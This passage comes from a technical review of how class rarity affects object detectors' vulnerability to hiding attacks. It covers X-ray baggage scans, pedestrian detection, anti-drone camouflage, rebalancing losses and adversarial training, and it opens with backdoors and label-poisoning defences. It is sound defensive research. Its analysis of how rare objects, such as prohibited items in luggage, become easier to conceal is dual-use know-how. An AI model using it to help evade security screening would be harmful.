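A backdoor can pass all these tests, because the detector finds the class normally until the trigger appears. Dahme therefore lists per-class results as a check that catches label flipping but not backdoors. In Dahme's own backdoor experiment, however, the network also misclassified trucks without the trigger, so per-class results would have revealed the problem. Further training doesn't reliably remove a backdoor either. When Lu and colleagues fine-tuned a poisoned Faster R-CNN detector, the attack's success rate at hiding a chosen class fell only from 86.2% to 76.5%. Pruning parts of the network lowered it to 61.8%, but also lowered mAP on clean images from 53.1 to 18.3.

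Another approach is to check the training labels. An inspector who looks only at boxes labelled "tram" won't find trams that someone has relabelled as cars. If 100 such trams are hidden among 50,000 car boxes, the inspector would have to look at about 1,500 randomly chosen boxes for a 95% chance of seeing one. Deleted boxes are even harder to find, because the inspector has to search whole images. Comparing class counts with an earlier copy of the data takes much less work, since a drop from 200 labels to 100 in one class is easy to notice.

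Dahme recommends storing a cryptographic fingerprint of the labels and data files at each stage and checking it before training. This check requires no test objects and would detect a change to even one label, whatever the size of the class. It can't detect labels that were already wrong before the first fingerprint, so it doesn't protect against a dishonest annotator. Having a second person label the same images independently would help guard against one, and for a rare class the extra work could be small if the images likely to contain it are known.

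## Concealment without a computed attack

A detector can miss an object even if nobody has altered its training data or computed a change to the image. A van may cover half of a tram, the street may be cluttered, or the tram may be painted unusually. Each of these weakens the visual evidence of the tram, and the weaker that evidence is, the more it matters how many trams the training set contained.

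The ideal classifier in the earlier example was trained on 10 trams and 990 other boxes. If a van hides most of a tram's distinctive features, the tram's score could fall from 0.99 to 0.45. With equal numbers of trams and other boxes in training, the score would barely change. At a detection threshold of 0.3, the first classifier misses the tram once its visible features are less than about 42 times as common among trams as among other boxes. The classifier trained on equal numbers still detects the tram when those features are equally common in both groups, though it would also raise many false alarms.

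This assumes that covering an object removes the same amount of evidence whether its class is rare or common. Covering an object may remove more if its class is rare, because a detector trained on a few trams may have learned to recognise only one or two of their parts.

### Overlap in baggage scans

X-ray scans of baggage are heavily cluttered, and some classes of object appear in them much more often than others. X-rays pass through most materials, so when two objects in a suitcase overlap, the scan usually shows both, with their outlines mixed together.

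The HiXray dataset consists of 45,364 scans from an international airport, in which professional inspectors labelled eight classes of item. Tao, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Real-world X-ray Security Inspection*, trained several detectors on it and reported AP for each class:

| Class | Training objects | AP, YOLOv5 | AP, FCOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile phone | 43,204 | 98.0 | 88.9 |
| Portable charger, prismatic cell | 9,919 | 95.5 | 88.6 |
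| Laptop | 8,046 | 97.9 | 89.9 |
| Cosmetics | 7,969 | 63.7 | 63.0 |
| Portable charger, cylindrical cell | 6,216 | 94.5 | 86.4 |
| Tablet | 3,921 | 94.9 | 88.9 |
| Water | 2,471 | 92.8 | 86.8 |
| Nonmetallic lighter | 706 | 16.3 | 13.3 |

For YOLOv5, the rank correlation between class size and AP is 0.81, but six of the eight classes have APs within about 5 points of one another, even though there are 17 times as many phones as water containers. Cosmetics do far worse than water despite having three times as many examples. Only the lighters' low AP seems to be due to rarity, and Tao and colleagues attribute it instead to the lighters' small size and a material that contrasts little with the background. They attribute the result for cosmetics to varied shapes.

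They did not test these explanations against rarity. With 706 lighters, the class would probably fall in LVIS's frequent group, so a lack of examples is not an obvious reason for its AP of 16. Cutting the water containers to 706 would help settle the question. If their AP stayed near 90, the lighters' appearance would be the more likely cause.

Four years later, *Illicit object detection in X-ray imaging using deep learning techniques* (Cani, Diou and colleagues, 2025) compared ten detectors on six X-ray datasets, and lighters were still the problem class in HiXray. An object's material and shape strongly affected how well detectors found it. But material and shape can't fully explain the results, because guns were the easiest class and wrenches the hardest in SIXray, while the order was reversed in PIDray. Guns outnumber wrenches in SIXray, so frequency may have contributed there. The bags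 also differ, since PIDray includes many deliberately hidden items.

PIDray gives the clearest measure of what such concealment does to detection. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *PIDray*, divided its test scans into those with one prohibited item, those with several, and those with deliberately hidden items. The AP here is the average over 12 classes and over IoU requirements from 0.50 to 0.95:

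| Detector | One item | Several items | Hidden items |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 57.9 | 47.4 | 28.5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 65.8 | 56.9 | 44.2 |
| Cascade Mask R-CNN | 71.9 | 63.2 | 46.8 |
| The researchers' own | 74.5 | 64.8 | 53.0 |

Every detector did much worse on hidden items, even without a computed pattern to hide them. FCOS lost half of its AP, and the best detector lost almost 30%. PIDray's 12 classes are also unequal in size, but an average over all of them can't show whether the rare ones lost more.

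### Rare in training and rare in use

A class can be rare in the training data, in the scenes where the detector is used, or both. Its prevalence is how common it is in those scenes. Prevalence doesn't change the share of objects a trained detector misses, because the detector scores each image the same way regardless of the images before it. Human searchers, by contrast, tend to miss a target more often when such targets are rare.

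Prevalence does change the share of a detector's reports that are correct. Suppose a classifier flags 80% of scans with scissors and 0.5% of scans with no prohibited item. Among 200 scans with scissors and 18,000 with no prohibited item, it makes 160 correct reports and 90 false ones, a precision of 64%. With 180,000 harmless scans, the false reports rise to 900 and precision falls to 15%, although the classifier misses the same 40 scans with scissors.

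This matters for reading the results on SIXray, a collection of over a million scans from subway stations, of which fewer than 1% contain a prohibited item. Miao, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *SIXray*, trained networks to label whole scans at three ratios of harmless scans to scans with a prohibited item. They left out hammers, which had only 60 examples. One of their networks, DenseNet, had these AP values:

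| Class | Examples in the full dataset | 10 to 1 | 100 to 1 | 1,000 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pliers | 3,961 | 87.6 | 62.7 | 18.1 |
| Gun | 3,131 | 87.4 | 83.2 | 75.0 |
| Wrench | 2,199 | 64.2 | 37.7 | 23.6 |
| Knife | 1,943 | 87.7 | 77.2 | 65.6 |
| Scissors | 983 | 60.0 | 24.9 | 14.2 |

Scissors, the rarest class, had the lowest AP at every ratio, which Miao and colleagues attribute to the small number of training examples. Among the other classes, AP did not follow class frequency. Knives had higher AP than wrenches at every ratio, and pliers, the most frequent class, fell almost as low as scissors at the highest ratio.

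The first two ratios use the same scans with prohibited items, so the number of scissors did not change when their AP fell from 60 to 25. The researchers added harmless scans to both the training and the test data, so the results combine the effects of skewed training and of prevalence on precision. At 1,000 to 1, they also kept only 1,000 of the 8,929 scans with prohibited items. Testing one trained network at all three ratios would show how much of the fall comes from prevalence alone.

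The network also seems to have learned less about scissors themselves. For each class, Miao and colleagues found the point in the scan that most supported the label and checked whether it lay on the object. At a ratio of 10 to 1, the point lay on the object for 35% of scissors and for 60% to 74% of objects in the other classes. The network may have relied partly on the scissors' surroundings, although it was trained only on labels for whole scans, without bounding boxes.

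Newer detectors score much higher on SIXray. Cani and colleagues measured an mAP of 90% for YOLOv8, and Hossain, Mahin and colleagues (2026), in *CRaFT-XDet*, report 94% for their own detector. These figures aren't comparable with the table because they measure detection rather than whole-scan labelling. Cani and colleagues also used a version of SIXray with 11,401 scans, apparently almost all containing a prohibited item, which avoids most of the false alarms that a million harmless bags could cause. In their tests, wrenches had the lowest score, although scissors were rarer.

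A detector's AP can barely change even when its error rate falls sharply. In an experiment on PIDray, Zhang and colleagues trained a Cascade Mask R-CNN detector with and without harmless scans. Including them raised AP only from 63.2 to 63.7, but at a detection threshold of 0.5, the error rate in deciding whether a scan contained any prohibited item fell from 21.4% to 4.8%.

### Children and strollers

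Some classes that are rare in driving data are very important to detect. The nuScenes dataset labels many kinds of road user, but its standard test leaves out some rare classes, such as strollers, and merges others, counting adults, children, construction workers and police officers all as pedestrians. *Towards Long-Tailed 3D Detection* (2022) tests detectors on every labelled class. The detectors must place a three-dimensional box around each object. When the researchers simply retrained existing detectors on all the classes, average precision was 0.1 out of 100 for children and 0.1 for strollers.

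The gap between common and rare classes was still wide in 2026. An updated version of *Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Fusion* (2023) reports that CCF, a 2026 detector that combines several kinds of sensor data, had an mAP of 79.8 on common classes and 9.2 on rare ones.

A car may still detect children even when its detector's AP for them is near zero. Labeling a child as an adult lowers the AP for children, but the car still has a pedestrian to avoid. Many of the errors could be of this kind, because adults resemble children and are a frequent class. Measuring how often children go undetected would require counting those for whom the detector reports no person at all.

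*Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) found that leading pedestrian detectors did clearly worse on children. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) examined eight detectors by gender, age and skin tone. It reports a 20.14% higher miss rate for children than for adults, and the difference was statistically significant for every detector.

These differences don't show that children are harder to detect because they are rare in training data. The comparisons didn't vary the training data, so they can't separate the effect of rarity from the effect of size. *Bias Behind the Wheel* offers evidence that size matters, since both children and undetected pedestrians tended to have smaller bounding boxes. Comparing children with adults far enough away to have boxes of the same height would control for this. If children were still missed more often, retraining the detector with more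 children in the data would show whether their number matters. Linking a gap between skin tones to training frequency would require the same kind of retraining test.

### Rare appearances in frequent classes

If adults and children are merged into one pedestrian class, the class counts don't show that children are rare. Suppose a test contains 9,800 adults and 200 children, and a detector finds 90% of the adults but 30% of the children. Its recall for pedestrians is 88.8%, close to its recall for adults, even though it misses most of the children.

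Merging a rare class into a frequent one can also help the detector find the rare objects. Adults in the training set lower the score of a separate "child" class but raise the score of a shared "pedestrian" class, and the detector can use what it has learned about adults' heads and legs to find children. A rare appearance within a frequent class therefore differs from a rare class, because the frequent class's other examples can help. They help more when they share more features with the unusual one.

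Many examples may still contain little variety. To build PIDray, staff placed prepared items in people's bags, using 2 to 15 physical objects per class. Thousands of scans could therefore show the same few objects at different angles and under different clutter. Unless some objects appear only in the test scans, the results may overstate how well a detector would find unfamiliar objects.

From about August 2023, during the war in Ukraine, observers saw old tyres laid across the wings of Russian bombers. In September 2024, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that with tyres on the wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". Newdick (2026), in *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, notes that she was speaking about AI models and datasets more generally. Her example fits the idea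 that a detector trained on many ordinary aircraft can fail on an unusual one. But she gave no error rates, and her remark doesn't show that tyres saved any aircraft. The tyres may also work by covering the wings' outline, which would make detection harder even if the training set contained many images of tyre-covered aircraft.

The trucks in Newdick's June 2026 report had white stripes or leaf-like swirls painted over dark green, even on their wheels. The paint appears to be meant for the cameras of drones that recognise targets automatically. Nobody has published a measurement of its effect. Newdick points out that infrared cameras may be less affected, and that the painted trucks are easier for people to see than ordinary trucks.

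He also suggests that a drone could learn to look for the pattern, because nothing else on the battlefield looks like it. A very distinctive feature can make up for a shortage of examples, so after training on a handful of photographs, a detector might use the paint to find the object it was meant to hide. There would be no examples of a new pattern, however, and Moore worried that programmers could spend a lot of time on one pattern and gain very little once another appeared.

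If such paint works, retraining would also show why. If a detector finds painted trucks reliably after training on some of them, it missed them before because they were unfamiliar. If it still misses them, the paint probably hides features the detector uses.

### Varying cover and class size together

Neither the PIDray nor the HiXray results can show whether clutter harms rare classes more than frequent ones. That would require results for each class at different levels of overlap, but the PIDray results don't separate the classes and the HiXray results don't vary the overlap. Comparing PIDray's easy scans with its hidden ones also isn't a controlled test, because the bags and the objects differ.

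Newer datasets could make such a test easier. *Prohibited Items Segmentation via Occlusion-aware Bilayer Modeling* (2025) adds labels for the covered areas to PIDray and another X-ray collection. *OneFocus* (2026) introduces MMXray, which has 52,124 captioned scans in 28 classes. Some of these scans are synthetic, made with a method based on X-ray physics, because existing datasets often lacked heavily covered items.

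An experimenter could use a similar method to add clutter to a test scan in small steps, and after each step run detectors trained on all or only some of a class's examples. The amount of clutter at which each detector first misses the object would measure how easily the object is hidden, as the smallest successful change does in a computed attack. For street scenes, the experimenter could instead cover a growing share of each object or add blur and noise.

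The results would need careful reading. Suppose recall came out as follows:

| Training examples of the class | Object uncovered | Object half covered |
|---|---|---|
| All | 95% | 80% |
| One tenth | 70% | 35% |

Covering the object reduces the odds of detection by a similar factor in both rows, from 19 to 4 in the first and from 2.3 to 0.54 in the second, so the cover removes about as much evidence in each case. Recall falls by 35 points for the rare class, compared with 15 in the first row, because the rare class starts closer to the threshold. If the odds had fallen by a much larger factor in the second row, the detector would also have learned less about how to recognise the rare object from its parts, and lowering the threshold for that class would not fully make up for it.

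## Rebalancing a detector and its effect on hiding

Developers can rebalance a detector by lowering the threshold for a rare class, correcting the detector's scores after training, changing the loss, repeating images of rare objects or adding new ones. Published tests of these methods almost always measure accuracy on undisturbed images. No published study appears to have corrected a detector for class-frequency skew and then tested whether objects in its rare classes became harder to hide. The likely effect depends on whether a method only raises a class's scores or also improves the features used to compute them.

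### A lower threshold for one class

At a threshold of 0.3, the object scoring 0.45 in the earlier example has a hiding margin of 0.41. Lowering the threshold for that class to 0.15 raises the margin to log(0.45/0.15) = 1.10, the same as for the object scoring 0.9 at a threshold of 0.3.

The new threshold doesn't change how strongly the image affects the score. In a detector with sigmoid scores, hiding the object now takes 1.5 units of change instead of 0.65. That is still half the 3.0 units needed for the object scoring 0.9.

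The lower threshold also lets through more false alarms. Suppose a test contains 100 trams. At 0.3, the detector finds 60 of them and reports 20 false ones. At 0.15, it finds 75 and reports 150 false ones, so precision falls from 75% to 33%. An attacker can also create false trams more easily. If a patch of road scores 0.05 for "tram", the attacker has to raise its logit by 2.1 to reach the higher threshold but only by 1.2 to reach the lower one.

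### Correcting the scores

In a detector with sigmoid scores, lowering the threshold from 0.3 to 0.15 has the same effect as adding 0.89 to the class's logit. With softmax, correcting a class's logit also changes the scores of the other classes, so the treatment of the background matters.

*A Systematic Review on Long-Tailed Learning* (2024) describes such corrections as changes to a trained model's outputs that leave its features as they were. One of the methods that the review covers, NorCal, divides each object class's score by a power of its number of training examples, n_y:

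p_y / n_y^γ

It leaves the background's score alone and then rescales everything to add up to 1. *Fractal Calibration for long-tailed object detection* starts from the logarithmic correction described earlier, with each class's size measured against the average class size n̄:

z_y + log(n̄ / n_y)

Suppose the training set has 10 trams and 1,000 cars, and a box contains a tram that the detector mostly takes for background or a car. With γ = 1 and natural logarithms, the two corrections give these scores:

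| | Tram | Car | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Divided by class size | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.99 |
| Compared with average class size | 0.78 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

Both corrections make the score for "tram" 11 times the score for "car", but at a threshold of 0.3 the detector reports a tram only with the second. Dividing by class size lowers every object class relative to the background, so the tram's score falls from 0.05 to 0.01. A correction can therefore raise AP by improving the order of predictions while making objects easier to hide at a fixed threshold, so the user would also have to lower the threshold.

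*Fractal Calibration* then adjusts for where objects appear in images. Hats, for example, are mostly near the top. For each class, the method calculates a number between 0 and 2 that measures how evenly its objects are spread over the image, and divides the class's score by a power of that number. This adjustment is also fixed for each class, so it may move a tram's score away from the threshold, but it doesn't teach the detector more about trams.

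### Changing the loss

Equalization loss protects rare classes during training. For each box and each class j, Tan and colleagues multiply the loss by

w_j = 1 − E × T_j × (1 − y_j)

E is 1 if the box contains an object, T_j is 1 if class j is rare, and y_j is 1 if the object belongs to class j. The weight is zero only when class j is rare and the box contains an object of another class. A car therefore no longer lowers the score for "tram", but a patch of road still does, because without any negative examples the detector would report trams everywhere.

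This raised AP for rare classes by about 4 points on the first version of LVIS, but only from 0.0 to 2.1 on version 1.0. In *Equalization Loss v2*, Tan and colleagues attribute the weakness to the remaining push from the background. Their second version keeps a running ratio g of the upward to the downward pushes on each class and weights new examples by

negatives: f(g) = 1 / (1 + e^(−12(g − 0.8)))

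positives: 1 + 4(1 − f(g))

When g is close to 0, as it is for the rarest classes, positives count five times and negatives hardly count. When g is 1, the weights are about 1.3 for positives and 0.9 for negatives. The method also adds an objectness score, shared by all classes, to limit false alarms. Rare AP on LVIS 1.0 rose from 0.0 to 1.9 with the objectness score, to 7.3 with weaker negatives, and to 14.9 with stronger positives. *The Equalization Losses* later extended the idea to focal loss, and Tan and colleagues report an AP of 29.2 over all LVIS classes with a one-stage detector.

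Balanced group softmax, the method that Li and colleagues used to retrain the last layer, divides the classes into four groups by number of training examples: fewer than 10, 10 to 100, 100 to 1,000, and more than 1,000. Classes compete only within their group, so cars can't directly lower the scores for trams. Each group also has an "others" class for everything outside it, and a separate output distinguishes objects from background. Without these additions, rare AP rose from 4.1 to 8.5, but AP for frequent classes fell from 29.3 to 22.0, because at least one class in every group got a high score for every box.

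When a detector trains on a box containing a car, Wang and colleagues' adaptive class suppression loss lowers another class's score only if that score is at least 0.7, regardless of how many training examples that class has. On the first version of LVIS, the loss raised AP on rare classes from 7.4 to 18.6, compared with a detector trained for equally long. But if a pair of sunglasses scores 0.6 for "eye mask", the loss doesn't lower that score, so at a threshold of 0.3 the detector might report an eye mask too.

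### Repeating images

Repeat factor sampling shows the detector images of rare classes more often. If a class appears in a share f of the training images, its repeat factor is

r = max(1, √(t / f))

and each image uses the largest factor of any class in it. With the usual t of 0.001 and 100,000 images, a class that appears in 10 images has a factor of 3.2, and one that appears in 1,000 images has a factor of 1. For a classifier without useful features, the repetition would raise the rarer class's logit by about 1.2. The difference in class size lowers it by 4.6, so most of the shift remains.

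Tan and colleagues compared several of these methods on LVIS 1.0 with the same Mask R-CNN design. These results are from 2020:

| Training method | AP, rare | AP, frequent |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0 | 27.4 |
| Equalization loss | 2.1 | 27.2 |
| Repeat factor sampling | 11.5 | 28.0 |
| Last layer retrained on balanced samples | 11.9 | 29.0 |
| Balanced group softmax | 13.1 | 28.2 |
| Equalization loss v2 | 14.9 | 28.6 |

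Retraining only the last layer on balanced samples worked about as well as repeating images throughout training. Most of the benefit of repetition therefore probably comes from a less biased classifier rather than better features, which is plausible because the repeated images contain no new trams. In the tests by Li and colleagues, repetition also made training take 1.7 times as long, and applying it to an already trained detector worked slightly less well, which they attribute to overfitting.

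### Higher AP, lower scores

These gains in AP don't show how far the scores are from a detection threshold. Li and colleagues also tested weighting each class in the loss in inverse proportion to its number of examples, with weights limited to between 0.01 and 5 and the background weight set to 1. For classes with more than 1,000 examples, AP stayed at 30, but the share of candidate boxes that got the right label fell from 46% to 17%.

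The weights may explain this. If a car has a weight of 0.01 and a patch of background has a weight of 1, an ideal classifier's odds for "car" against background are 100 times lower than with equal weights. The "car" scores stay in nearly the same order, so AP barely changes. But with softmax, any class that isn't ranked first scores below 0.5, so many more cars are probably close to the threshold or below it. Rebalancing may therefore make frequent classes easier to hide even if their AP is unaffected.

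Scores for rare classes can also be low even after a large gain in AP. Balanced group softmax more than quadrupled rare AP, but the detector correctly labeled only 7.5% of candidate boxes for classes with 10 to 100 examples, up from 2.5%.

When retraining enlarges a rare class's weights, the logit also becomes more sensitive to changes in the image. In the earlier example of halved weights, restoring them would make the object only 43% harder to hide. Adding a constant to the logit would raise the score without increasing this sensitivity, but would cause more false alarms.

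Equalization loss v2 and balanced group softmax also multiply each class score by an objectness score that all classes share. As with YOLOv3, rebalancing the class scores therefore offers little protection against an attack that drives objectness towards zero.

Testing these predictions would require more than one kind of attack. Wu and colleagues found that some rebalancing methods for image classifiers appeared to increase robustness only because they made the attack less effective, and the same could happen in detectors.

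### Beyond class counts

Researchers still build on these methods. *Improving Long-Tailed Object Detection with Balanced Group Softmax and Metric Learning* (2025) reports an mAP of 24.5 on LVIS 1.0 and gives the previous best as 24.0. It also trains the detector to give objects of the same class similar features and objects of different classes dissimilar ones. The detector then labels an object by comparing it with the training examples whose features are closest. If this separates rare classes from their lookalikes, an attacker might have to change an object more to make the detector mistake it for another class.

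Other work questions whether class size is the right basis for rebalancing at all. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Information Density Imbalance in Visual Object Detection*, found a correlation of only −0.17 between the number of examples and AP on Pascal VOC. With 20 classes, that is too weak to distinguish from no relationship. They propose a measure called information density:

information density = diversity of a class's features / total area of its boxes

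Classes with a higher density had lower AP, and the relationship became stronger during training. Using density to adjust three existing losses reduced the differences between classes on VOC, LVIS and a long-tailed version of COCO. Unlike weighting by class counts, this approach gives extra weight to small and varied objects. But density still depends on frequency, because total area grows with the number of objects. If two classes have equally large and diverse objects, the one with a tenth as many objects has ten times the density.

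### Balancing classes during adversarial training

Adversarial training directly trains a detector to resist attacks, but one class can dominate that training. The attack used in training changes the image to increase the total loss over all objects. Suppose 18 anchors match cars and 2 match a tram, each with the same loss. The cars then account for 90% of the total, so the attack mostly disturbs the cars, and the detector gets little training in finding trams under attack.

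Chen, Kung and Chen (2021), in *Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training for Object Detection*, average the loss within each class first and then over the C classes in the image:

L = (1/C) × Σ_i (1/n_i) × (sum of the losses for class i)

Here n_i is the number of anchors that match class i in that image. Cars and trams now contribute half each. The researchers also cap each object's loss so that a single badly detected object can't dominate.

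They trained SSD, a one-stage detector, with attacks that could change each pixel by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The mAP on COCO at an IoU of 0.5 was:

| Training | Clean | PGD on the classification loss | Class-weighted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45.1 | 3.0 | 0.3 |
| Earlier adversarial training | 24.2 | 13.0 | 7.7 |
| With capped losses | 21.1 | 10.0 | 7.4 |
| With capped losses and class weights | 23.7 | 14.2 | 9.2 |

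Class weights improved all three results compared with capping alone. On VOC, they barely changed the average, which Chen and colleagues attribute to each VOC image having fewer classes.

They describe the improvement as even across classes, but their results for individual VOC classes don't support this well. These are some of the AP values under the class-weighted attack:

| Class | Capped losses | Capped losses and class weights |
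|---|---|---|
| Car | 42.5 | 43.5 |
| Person | 31.1 | 31.6 |
| Bus | 27.8 | 26.6 |
| Cat | 10.0 | 8.7 |
| Dog | 7.1 | 9.3 |
| Cow | 5.8 | 3.3 |

Class weights raised AP for 7 of the 20 classes, lowered it for 12 and left one unchanged. AP fell for cows, which already had the lowest. Under another attack, from earlier work, AP rose from 5.4 to 8.9 for cows and from 8.0 to 11.6 for dogs, but fell from 31.5 to 25.1 for trains. Frequency doesn't explain the ranking of the classes either. AP for buses was nearly as high as for people, who are 21 times as common in VOC, while cats, dogs and cows had the lowest AP with class weights. This may be because they resemble one another and other animals, which was probably also the reason for cats in the classifier experiments.

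The method would probably do little for a class that is rare in the whole training set, because it balances classes only within each image. If trams appear in 1% of images, the other 99% still give the detector no examples of trams. Combining class weights with repeat factor sampling would address both problems, though the detector would still train on the same few trams.

The class-weighted attack also helps measure how hard each class is to hide. Against an ordinary detector, an attack without class weights left an AP of 9.2 for bicycles and 9.1 for potted plants. Class weights reduced both to 0.1 or less, while the AP for cars rose from 1.0 to 9.2. An attack on the total loss can therefore make some classes look harder to hide than they are, and in crowded street scenes these could easily be the rare classes.

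Adversarial training halved clean mAP on COCO, which is a serious drawback for classes whose objects already score close to the threshold. The detector could miss more of these objects in ordinary use than the training prevents attacks from hiding.

### The 2026 benchmark

Winter and colleagues report a much smaller cost. They took a YOLOv3 detector trained on COCO and fine-tuned it on attacked VOC images. The attacks were OSFD, which disrupts features, and EBAD, which changes labels. The mAP on VOC was:

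| Fine-tuned on | Clean | OSFD | Strong EBAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.8 | 6.6 | 18.1 |
| Clean images | 75.8 | 8.3 | 28.1 |
| OSFD | 73.5 | 69.1 | 53.5 |
| 75% OSFD, 25% strong EBAD | 73.0 | 68.9 | 64.8 |

The mixture protected against both attacks and lowered the score on clean images by less than 3 points. But these results probably overstate the protection against an attacker who knows the new detector. The detector trained on OSFD scored 73.9 under a weaker attack, slightly more than on clean images. That would be surprising if the researchers had computed the attack against the retrained detector, so they probably reused images computed against the original one. The detectors that Chen and colleagues tested did far worse under attack.

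The benchmark also doesn't include a hiding attack, because Winter and colleagues found no recent one with available code. The results are still relevant because OSFD makes many objects disappear as a side effect. But they are averaged over classes, so they don't show whether adversarial training protects rare classes as well as frequent ones.

### More examples, real or synthetic

Collecting more images of a rare class can improve both the detector's scores for that class and the features it learns for it. Images of more trams, in different streets and weather, for example, give the detector more ways to recognise a tram, so an attacker may have to disturb more of the tram to hide it.

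The benchmark gives some indication of what extra real images from the right setting do, although these images weren't chosen for rare classes. Fine-tuning on clean VOC images raised mAP under a weak version of EBAD from 22.0 to 48.7. Most of the gain came from classifying objects more accurately, and the detector got hardly any better at finding them. The share of objects that it both found and labelled correctly rose from 42% to 61%, but AP with all classes merged into one rose only from 64.7 to 65.6.

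Synthetic objects are cheaper than real ones. *Gen-n-Val* (2025) describes a system that generates pictures of objects, checks them and pastes them into LVIS images. It added 727,393 objects to give every class at least 1,000 images, and mAP for rare classes was 7.6 points higher than for detectors trained on LVIS alone. With a minimum of 10 images per class, the gain was 0.9 points and took only about 1,800 added objects, about 400 times fewer.

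These gains are in accuracy on clean images. Generated objects could also make a class harder to hide if they add real variety. In classifiers, Yue and colleagues traced the robustness gained from data augmentation to more diverse examples. But a pasted tram may have unnatural edges or stand in an unlikely place, and a detector that relies on such cues could miss real trams or be easy to fool. Measuring the smallest image change that hides the same real trams, before and after adding synthetic trams to the training data, would show which effect is larger.

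### Large-scale pretraining

Pretraining has improved rare-class accuracy more than any of the older losses. *LV-OSD* (2026) uses a widely used test in which detectors train on boxes from only the frequent and common classes in LVIS, then must find objects from the 337 rare classes. These open-vocabulary detectors build on models such as CLIP, which learned to match images with text. Two earlier detectors in the comparison, Detic and CORA+, score 24.9 and 28.1 on the rare classes, with additional ImageNet pictures in training. Another detector scores 28.9 on rare classes and 30.6 on frequent ones, a gap of 1.7 points.

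That is a large change from the detectors of 2020, and it suggests that pretraining supplies features that a detector can't learn from a few boxes. But these classes, like the vultures mentioned earlier, may be common in the pretraining data. The comparison also measures AP on clean images, so it doesn't show whether scores for rare classes are as high, or fall as slowly under attack, as scores for frequent ones.

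The usual definition of the hiding margin doesn't fit some newer systems. *Detect Anything via Next Point Prediction* (2025) presents Rex-Omni, a multimodal language model that outputs box coordinates one after another instead of scoring a fixed set of candidates. On LVIS, models of this kind generally did better than traditional detectors. They don't give each box a confidence score, so there is no threshold to lower for a rare class, and an experimenter would have to measure hiding by the smallest change that makes the model omit an object.

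Evidence on the robustness of newer detectors is mixed. Winter and colleagues found that most attacks computed on other detectors lowered the mAP of DINO, a transformer-based detector, by less than 5%. OSFD lowered it by 15% when computed on Faster R-CNN and by 27% when computed on YOLOv3, but by 40% when computed on a Mask R-CNN detector with the same family of backbone as DINO. Attackers with full access to transformer-based detectors have done far more damage. For example, an attack by Yahn and colleagues left ViTDet with an mAP below 1. If attacks transfer more easily between detectors with similar backbones, widely shared pretrained models could help attackers as well as developers, for both rare and frequent classes.
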